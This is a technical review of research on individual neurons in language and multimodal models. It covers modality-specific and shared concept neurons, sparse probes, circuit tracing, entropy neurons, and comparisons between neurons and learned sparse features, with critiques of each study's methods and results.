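Image tokens come in one block, often before the question, so a position neuron like those in OPT, which stays silent until a certain point in the input, could look like a text neuron. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, shuffled the patches within each image and report that their selected neurons were stable. But shuffling patches doesn't move the image block. Putting the question before the image would be a better test for position effects.

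Image tokens also have much longer vectors than text tokens. *LatentLens* (2026) found longer image vectors in all nine combinations of language model and image encoder it compared, often by a factor of 10 to 100. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) measured lengths of 10 to 1,000 for image tokens and 0.3 to 1 for text tokens. The markers around an image can also have unusually long vectors. In Qwen2-VL, *The Unseen Bias* (2025) found lengths of 2.3 and 2.5 for these markers and at most about 1 for any other token.

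In most current models, layer normalisation prevents a long vector from directly producing large activations, but a vector's length still affects how much each layer can change its direction in the residual stream. If a layer adds a vector of length 1 at a right angle to a text vector of length 1, the text vector turns by 45 degrees. The same addition turns an image vector of length 100 by only 0.6 degrees. The input that neurons receive from an image token may therefore barely change from one layer to the next, whatever the image shows.

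A difference in token count can also skew the comparison. A neuron's highest value over 196 image tokens will tend to exceed its highest value over a 15-word question, even if it doesn't respond more strongly to images.

### Neurons for kinds of picture

Huo, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *MMNeuron*, avoided some of these problems by comparing kinds of images with each other. They calculated LAPE's entropy score across five visual domains instead of languages: everyday scenes, medicine, documents, driving and remote sensing (pictures taken from above). They selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores in each part of two models, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP.

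In both language models, the number of selected neurons peaked at an intermediate layer, fell sharply and rose again near the output. Huo and colleagues propose three stages to match this pattern: the model aligns image features with its word vectors, processes their general meaning, and then prepares an answer. This reading is plausible, but each domain also had its own questions, and the activation frequencies covered the whole input, so a "driving neuron" might respond to the wording of questions about driving rather than to the images.

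The table shows scores in per cent before and after Huo and colleagues switched off the neurons specific to each domain, either in the language model alone or in every part of the multimodal model.

| Domain | LLaVA-NeXT: before | Language model | All parts | InstructBLIP: before | Language model | All parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | 74.9 | 75.7 | 73.5 | 66.1 | 67.1 | 68.6 |
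| Medicine | 34.4 | 34.5 | 34.5 | 28.1 | 32.6 | 30.9 |
| Driving | 20.6 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 20.6 | 24.2 | 18.0 |
| Remote sensing | 42.5 | 41.0 | 38.5 | 34.7 | 35.5 | 33.6 |
| Documents | 59.2 | 59.0 | 57.0 | 24.0 | 24.4 | 23.8 |

Switching off the language model's neurons raised the score in eight of ten cases. The largest loss was 4 points, and the effects on accuracy were not compared with those of removing random neurons. The driving scores look especially unreliable, because removing the selected neurons in LLaVA-NeXT's projection raised the driving score from 20.6 to 24.2 without measurably changing the vectors in the model's last layer.

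Those vectors help to show whether the neurons are redundant or the selection is wrong. In LLaVA-NeXT, removing the language model's selected neurons changed the last layer's vectors by 0.1% or less, while removing random neurons from all parts of the model changed them by 8% to 33%. If the selected neurons contributed a lot but others duplicated their work, removing them should usually change the vectors noticeably but leave the answer intact. Instead, they seem to contribute almost nothing, which suggests a problem with the selection. The entropy score depends only on how often a neuron is active, so it can easily pick neurons that contribute little.

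Redundancy is more plausible in LLaVA-NeXT's image encoder. Removing the selected neurons there changed the final vectors by 17% to 50%, and in every domain the change was larger than with random removal. Yet no score fell by more than 0.9 points. Huo and colleagues conclude that the models don't make full use of domain-specific information. This conclusion fits the encoder results, but not the nearly inert neurons in the language model.

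### MINER's modality-specific neurons

In *MINER*, Huang, Huo and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons tied to text, images, video or sound in Qwen2-VL and Qwen2-Audio. They grouped each input's tokens by modality, with markers as a separate group, and gave every neuron five scores for each group: the share of tokens on which its value was positive, its mean value, its maximum value, and two averages weighted by attention. One average gave more weight to tokens that receive attention from others, and the other to tokens that attend to others.

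They then combined the scores and tried four ways of selecting neurons:

- the same number for each modality in every layer;
- the same number for each modality, from any layers;
- the same number in each layer, for any modality;
- the highest scores overall.

With 2% of neurons masked (set to zero), Qwen2-VL's average score fell from 0.56 to as little as 0.24, while masking a random 2% had practically no effect in a separate comparison. The selected neurons clearly matter, but the main test masked the neurons for all modalities at once. The team repeated the selection with different datasets, and the results for single datasets give some idea of how specific the damage was:

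| Data used to select neurons | Text in images (TextVQA) | Caption similarity (COCO) | Text-only exam (MMLU) | Video questions (MSVD-QA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masking | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| TextVQA | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| COCO | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| MMLU | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| MSVD-QA | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.32 |

The neurons selected with video questions lowered scores the most on every test, tying with another set on captions. Those selected with the text-only exam lowered scores on that exam the least. Qwen2-Audio's score on the exam fell from 0.40 to 0.01 or less with every selection. This is far below chance, so the model had probably stopped giving valid answers.

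This lack of specificity is unsurprising, because none of the five scores compares modalities, just as Leng and Xiong's score doesn't compare tasks. The choice of score also mattered a lot. Of 40 combinations of scores and selection strategies, 38 left the test score at 0.76 or higher, but one reduced it to 0.17. That combination used the mean and maximum without limits per layer or modality, so it may have selected a few neurons with extreme values that the model needs for any input. Selecting by activation frequency alone, as in MMNeuron, left the test score at 0.88 or 0.89.

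Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) argue in *From Heads to Neurons* that ranking neurons by activation size produces many false positives, since a highly active neuron may suppress the answer or add information that later attention layers ignore. They gave LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL four tasks on the same images, so differences between images couldn't explain the results. Neurons important for several tasks mattered more than those tied to only one.

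Huang and colleagues also describe two patterns in two-dimensional maps of the models' token vectors. In deeper layers, the points for audio tokens stretch towards those for text, which they call "semantic probing". They suggest this shows the model aligning key information from sound with text. The points for markers settle at the ends of elongated text clusters, which they call "semantic telomeres" after the caps on chromosomes. But the maps are weak evidence of alignment because the mapping method, t-SNE, mainly preserves which points are close neighbours and can distort the shapes of clusters.

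Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, compared modalities more directly. For each neuron in LLaVA 1.5, they took the 50 image-text pairs that activated it most and checked whether it responded strongly to several image tokens, several text tokens, or both. About 5.4% of neurons were clearly visual, 14.2% textual and 5.5% multimodal, while 5.7% met neither condition. The remaining 69% had no clear class.

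The visual and text neurons were mostly in early and middle layers, and the multimodal ones were mostly in later layers. Xu and colleagues removed only the neurons that met neither condition. This did less harm than removing neurons at random, but it doesn't test whether the model needs its visual neurons for images.

### One neuron for a picture and a word

A neuron that responds to horses in both photographs and text does not help distinguish the two modalities, so a search for modality-specific neurons tends to discard it. Schwettmann and colleagues looked for neurons that link images and text in this way in GPT-J, which had been trained on text alone and was kept frozen. The image encoder had been trained on images alone, and only the projection between the two models was trained on captioned images.

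For each image, they used attribution to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the score of a noun in the caption. One high-scoring neuron in layer 14 responds to horses in images, and its output weights favour words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies". Removing up to 6,400 of the top-scoring neurons, about 1.4% of the total, lowered the noun's probability by 80% on average. Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers had little effect.

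The experiment shows that neurons trained only on text can help turn an image into a word. Part of the drop was predictable because the team chose the neurons for their estimated effect on that word. The study linked the neurons to text through their output weights, so it doesn't show that they respond when GPT-J reads about horses.

Pan and colleagues found similar neurons in LLaVA and InstructBLIP by measuring how much each neuron raised the score of the word the model was about to write. Altering a few of these neurons changed the output significantly and sometimes produced gibberish. Gibberish is as much a sign of general damage to the model as of a lost concept.

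### Concepts shared by sound and text

The best-controlled evidence for shared neurons comes from an October 2026 study of audio. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, tested how three models recognise animals, emotions, a speaker's gender and spoken languages. They gave each model recordings, such as an angry voice, and separately gave it descriptions, such as "The speaker feels angry". For each neuron $i$ and label $c$, they calculated

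$$s_i^m(c)=\mu_i^m(c)-\frac{1}{|C|-1}\sum_{c'\neq c}\mu_i^m(c')$$

where $\mu_i^m(c)$ is the neuron's average value for that label in modality $m$, either audio or text, and $C$ is the set of labels. Suppose a neuron averages 5.0 on angry voices and 4.0 on other voices, but 0.6 on descriptions of anger and 0.2 on other descriptions. A direct comparison would label it an audio neuron. The formula gives 1.0 for audio and 0.4 for text, so the neuron favours anger in both. Subtracting within each modality removes any constant difference between sound and text, including one caused by position or vector length.

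Lin and colleagues selected neurons with top scores in both modalities. They switched off more and more of them and recorded how many it took to lower accuracy by more than 10% of its original value, both on the target task and on the other three. In the table, the first number is for the target task and the second is for the others.

| Task | Qwen2.5-Omni | DeSTA2.5-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
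| Animals | 1,745 / 36,014 | 5,973 / 5,973 | 984 / 123,275 |
| Emotion | 1,618 / 71,812 | 10,336 / 26,763 | 5,862 / 180,203 |
| Gender | 1,255 / 264,115 | 317 / 93,948 | 74,073 / 251,664 |
| Spoken language | 3,817 / 107,461 | 5,430 / 5,430 | 19,538 / 102,782 |

The target task declined first in ten of twelve cases, although the gender result for Audio Flamingo 3 recurred in only 39% of resampled tests. Both exceptions involve DeSTA2.5-Audio, which also receives a written transcript when it detects speech. The transcript could reveal the spoken language, but it can't explain the result for animals.

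The team also tried to change the models' answers by taking the difference between the activations for two text descriptions and adding it to the shared neurons while the model processed audio. This produced the intended answer significantly more often than steering random neurons for 42 of 72 labels, but for only 7 of 24 in DeSTA2.5-Audio. In Qwen2.5-Omni, steering the shared neurons could make the model report "happy" for every silent recording, compared with 20% of them without steering and 45% with the best random set.

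The two experiments are good evidence that these neurons link the concepts in sound and text. But removing the most audio-specific neurons impaired recognition about as much as removing the shared ones, so recognition doesn't depend on the shared neurons alone. All the removal tests used audio. Asking questions about written descriptions of emotions would show whether the model needs the same neurons for text.

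### Separate routes to the same fact

Text and images may share neurons only for some concepts and in some models. In *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked InstructBLIP for the same facts by naming the subject in text, showing a picture of it, or doing both. For each version, they ranked neurons by their contribution to the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the top 1,000 neurons for text and for pictures overlapped by only 0.022. Adding the name to the picture hardly changed the top neurons, which overlapped by about 0.93 with those for the picture alone.

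Fu and colleagues conclude that the model stores knowledge in separate pathways for each modality. However, when the question included both a name and a picture, the model used almost none of the neurons it had used for the question with the name alone. An image may therefore change which neurons rank highest regardless of what it shows. Adding an irrelevant picture to the text-only question would test this.

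Their editing experiments support separate routes more directly. After they used existing methods to change a fact through questions with images, the models often still gave the old answer to a text-only question. The edited neurons evidently affected one route more than the other, though this doesn't prove that each route stores its own copy of the fact.

In *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) seem to find the opposite. Qwen2.5-Math, a text model, and Qwen2.5-VL, which also accepts images, shared 74.5% of the units that either used for multi-step problems. But their language models are closely related, so much of this overlap could be inherited. Also, most of the shared units were parts of attention matrices rather than feed-forward neurons. Removing the shared units reduced scores on a visual maths test to zero, much lower than removing random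 units did. This suggests a general breakdown more than the loss of a shared reasoning ability.

Removal tests therefore support shared concept neurons better than neurons reserved for one modality. The audio results show selective damage to particular concepts, and the GPT-J results show that neurons trained on text can be important for describing images. The claim of separate processing rests mainly on activation differences and failed edits. Researchers could test it by asking about the same facts in pictures and in words, switching off the neurons selected for each format, and checking whether this mainly harms answers to questions in that format.

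## Probes and circuit tracing: what single neurons can and cannot explain

Most of the searches described so far score each neuron separately and keep the highest scorers. A neuron with a mediocre score may still be important if later layers use it together with others, and a score can miss effects that reach the output by an unexpected route. To catch these cases, researchers test small groups of neurons together or trace how neurons affect the output.

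### Probing with a few neurons

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a property of the text, such as whether it is in French. A sparse probe may use only a set $S$ of at most $k$ neurons. It predicts that the property is present if

$$b+\sum_{i\in S} w_i a_i>0,\qquad |S|\le k$$

where $a_i$ is a neuron's value and the probe learns the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$. If the probe works well with $k=1$, a single neuron identifies the property. If it works only with larger $k$, the information is spread over several neurons.

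In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained sparse probes, each using only $k$ neurons, for over 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included natural and programming languages, parts of speech, compound words and facts about people. For most values of $k$, the team trained a probe on up to 256 neurons, dropped those with the smallest weights, retrained it, and repeated this until one neuron was left.

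For 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", the researchers found many single neurons that responded to the compound but not to phrases containing only one of its words. When they ran the models on more text, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases, which showed that the neurons were not dedicated detectors. (The token detectors in OPT had to pass a test that rules out such responses.) But the sum of three such neurons' activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed.

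Two made-up neurons are enough to show how this works:

| Phrase that has just ended | Neuron A | Neuron B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| prime factors | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| apple pie | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No cut-off on neuron A alone can identify "social security", because any cut-off low enough to include it also includes "prime factors". The same is true of neuron B and "apple pie". A cut-off of 3.5 on the sum of the two activations identifies "social security" every time. But someone who read only the passages that activate each neuron most would see "prime factors" for A and "apple pie" for B, and would have no reason to connect either neuron with "social security".

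The trick works only if no more than one two-word phrase can end at a given token. If "prime factors" and "apple pie" could end at the same token, the sum would be 6 and the probe would give a false positive. Gurnee and colleagues argue that phrases are especially easy to store in superposition because they can't coincide in this way. They also found large input weights and strongly negative biases in the first quarter of the layers, as their simplified model of superposition predicts. This suggests that early layers rely on combined coding much more than later ones do, though the weights are indirect evidence.

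Better accuracy at larger $k$ doesn't prove superposition by itself, because a probe can need several neurons even when each one has a single clear meaning. A probe for athletes might need several because the model has a neuron for each sport. A probe for living female soccer players might need three because the model represents "living", "female" and "plays soccer" separately.

### Neurons for French and for Go code

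In the middle layers, the team found neurons that seemed dedicated to one kind of text. One neuron responds to French, and another responds to the word "return" only in code written in Go. When the team set each neuron to zero, the model's loss rose on that neuron's kind of text and hardly changed on other kinds.

Removing one neuron raised the loss on French by an average of 8% in the 70M model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9B model, which has about 524,000. The effect was about 40 times smaller in a model with about 40 times as many neurons. Perhaps the larger model uses proportionally more neurons to recognize French, but two models are too few to tell.

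It is also very hard to prove that a neuron has only one meaning. The French neuron responds to French names in text in other languages. Another neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare in the test sample to lower the score much.

Larger models concentrated features in fewer neurons on average, but not consistently. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to read from a few neurons as models grew, while this changed little for parts of speech and compound words. Some simple features, such as capitalisation, can become harder to read from one neuron. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a small model has a single neuron for capital letters, while a large one may have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and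 shouting in online text.

### Tracing a circuit

A probe shows that information is present in a set of neurons, not that the model uses it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* addresses this by looking for circuits, using a test of grammar in Llama 3.1 8B. The model has to continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" and not "has". The method, called RelP, has four steps:

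1. Run the model on the sentence and on a version in which the subject changes from plural to singular, or the reverse.
2. Treat the attention patterns, the normalisation scale and the curved part of SiLU as constants.
3. Score each neuron as in attribution patching, by its estimated effect on the gap between the two verbs' scores.
4. Keep the neurons with the highest scores and replace the others with their average values, this time in the original model with nothing held constant.

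The second step makes the estimate less noisy, but the usual calculation still credits a gated neuron's full product $gu$ to each of its two factors, for a total of $2gu$. RelP halves the gradient at this point so that the contributions sum to $gu$.

To judge a circuit $C$, the team compares the gap $m$ between the verbs' scores in three cases:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

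Here $m(C)$ is the gap when only the circuit is intact, $m(\varnothing)$ the gap when every neuron is set to its average value, and $m(M)$ the gap in the full model. If these are 4.6, 1 and 5, faithfulness is 0.9. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but sets the circuit's neurons to their average values and leaves the rest intact. It should be close to zero, because otherwise the rest of the model can do the task without the circuit.

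About 200 neurons, out of roughly 459,000 in the model, were enough for near-perfect scores on both measures. The figure of 200 counts the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two. However, the task is only a choice between two verb forms in simple template sentences. The circuits also contain only feed-forward neurons, so they don't show how much the attention layers contribute.

When the team also limited which neurons could influence which others, a circuit needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. A diagram of that size would be unreadable, and the team acknowledges that even the lists of neurons are too long to interpret easily.

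### What the traced neurons do

The team also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 high-scoring neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's values by a suitable factor changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

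Selecting neurons by hand makes the circuit look cleaner than it is, since it leaves out nine tenths of the high-scoring neurons. The team had also excluded 12 neurons that were always active and appeared in the circuits for every dataset. They reasonably assumed that these neurons carry no task-specific information, but the model may still need them to answer.

The addition experiment shows more directly how activations can mislead. The team gave the model 10,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose contribution depended on the last digit of the sum. They found at least one for every digit. One neuron almost always contributed more when the sum ended in 1 than when it didn't. Its automatic description, written by another model from text that activates the neuron, was about the word "and" before lists. The description may be poor, but nothing in it would lead anyone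 to test the neuron on arithmetic.

To study language, the team asked the model for the opposites of six words, such as "big" and "hot", in nine languages. They scored each neuron by how well its contribution to the answer separated one language from the others. Hundreds of neurons separated a language very well, many of them perfectly. One neuron in the last layer accounted for about 24% of the output score on Hindi prompts and 0% on the others. Yet the team found no single neuron that controlled the output language. They suggest that different neurons contribute to different parts of the task, such as producing one part of speech in one language.

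With only 54 prompts, perfect separation is weaker evidence than it sounds. The six prompts in each language ask the same question about different words, so a neuron that responds to one word of the question can separate the languages perfectly. One of the top neurons for English responds to the word "Answer", which introduces the reply.

Groups of neurons have more effect than single neurons, as the experiments with amplified neurons showed. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that altering a small set of learned language features in the final layers also changes the output language. This may differ from the "say a capital" case because the model chooses a capital once per answer but has to keep choosing words in the right language.

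### Neurons that change only the model's confidence

Stolfo and colleagues worked out how the entropy neurons in GPT-2's last layer change the model's confidence:

1. The neuron adds a long vector to the residual stream.
2. Nearly all of this vector lies in directions that the unembedding matrix almost ignores. (This matrix turns the final residual stream into a score for every token.) GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions out of 768.
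3. The final layer normalisation divides the whole stream by its standard deviation, which the added vector has increased.
4. The part of the stream that determines the scores therefore shrinks, and so do the differences between the scores, which makes the probabilities more even.

If $s$ is the part of the stream that affects the scores and $n$ is the part that the unembedding matrix $W_U$ ignores, then, leaving out some details of the normalisation,

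$$\text{scores}\ \propto\ \frac{W_U\,s}{\sqrt{\|s\|^2+\|n\|^2}}$$

Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, giving probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. If the neuron makes $n$ long enough to double the denominator, the scores halve to 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%. The first token is still the most likely, but its probability has fallen by 20 percentage points.

To test this account, the team replaced each neuron's value with its average, once normally and once with the normalisation scale held fixed. Fixing the scale made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. For six entropy neurons, it made the effect on the loss much smaller, and in some cases the effect almost disappeared. The team found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

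In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) provide an independent check by replacing the changing normalisation scale in GPT-2 with a fixed number and briefly retraining the model. Replacing the activation of any of the top three entropy neurons with its average raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium, but had no effect in the fixed-scale version. Brief retraining with normal normalisation also reduced the neurons' effect, so retraining explains some of the reduction, but not all of it. The altered models were also overconfident, though Baroni and colleagues suspect that other changes contributed.

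The activations of entropy neurons can be misleading about their role. When Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small a passage of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy, several of these neurons changed their activity substantially during the copy. When the team stopped the strongest one from rising above its earlier average, the entropy of the predictions (a measure of uncertainty) fell by up to 70%. The neuron had therefore been making the model less confident, although its activity alone could suggest that it helped the model continue the repetition. Lower confidence slightly increases the loss when the model is right, and limits the loss when the model would otherwise be confidently wrong.

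"Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models" also identifies token frequency neurons, which move the model's predictions towards or away from the overall frequencies of words. The model tends to predict common words even more often than their frequency justifies, so one of these neurons lowers its confidence by suppressing them.

In circuit tracing, RelP treats the normalisation scale as a constant, so a neuron that works only by changing this scale should score close to zero and be missed. That probably matters little for studying how a model chooses between "has" and "have", but it would matter a lot for studying why a model is unsure. Entropy neurons don't explain every difference in confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in models before and after post-training, and concluded that they can't account for the change in confidence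 between the two.

### Neurons or learned features

Many researchers prefer to study features rather than single neurons. To find features, they train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few for each token. Each direction is a feature, and the aim, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is for each feature to have one meaning even where the neurons have several.

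There is good evidence that features are easier to interpret than single neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) compared 100 random features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random neurons. Another model wrote an explanation of each and then used it to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for the features. Most of the neurons the researchers inspected by hand responded in several unrelated contexts.

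Tracing circuits through neurons requires no extra training, and neurons have exact values that anyone can change directly. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, reconstructs activations imperfectly, and the part it misses may matter. On the grammar test, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that neuron circuits were about as small as circuits of learned features for the same faithfulness. With an older attribution method, the neuron circuits had to be somewhat larger. Earlier comparisons had also made neurons look worse by using the coordinates of the layer's output, which needed circuits about 100 times as large.

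Those who defend neurons as a unit of analysis can also argue that randomly chosen neurons poorly represent the ones that matter for a task. Ye and colleagues found that neurons were nearly as interpretable as learned features on current benchmarks, and better in some respects.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) is the most detailed comparison and covers 13 transcoders. Transcoders resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from its input. Many of their features are copies of single neurons, with closely matching input and output weights. In the late layers of the Gemma models, these copies made up 6% to 37% of the learned features but 58% to 83% of feature activations.

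Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights and checked which features appeared in both. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 recurred, and 7,600 of these were copies of neurons. They conclude that most of the features a transcoder learns reliably are neurons. This holds for most of the sizes they tried but not for the largest, a million features, where only 10,500 of the 22,000 recurring features were copies of neurons.

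They also report that the copies match the layer's response to small input changes much better than the other features do. This follows partly from the definition, since a feature with nearly the same weights as a neuron will tend to respond as the neuron does.

Learned features outperform neurons in other respects. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best learned feature for a phrase contained that phrase 76% of the time, while the text for the best neuron almost never did. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as features at their highest values, but harder over their full range. This supports the concern about Geva and colleagues' early experiment, which looked only at the top of each neuron's range. Copies of neurons were also rare in early layers, where the probes had found the most mixing.

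The claim that neurons need no training has a limit too. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in a layer, the model's predictions became much worse. They had to train a correction to the layer's output before the remaining neurons preserved the predictions better than a transcoder did.

Neurons also mix meanings after the early layers. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 respond, but each has several meanings and none is dedicated to that colour. Transcoder features that combine two to four neurons do isolate the colour. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself uses such combinations or whether they are merely convenient for the transcoder.
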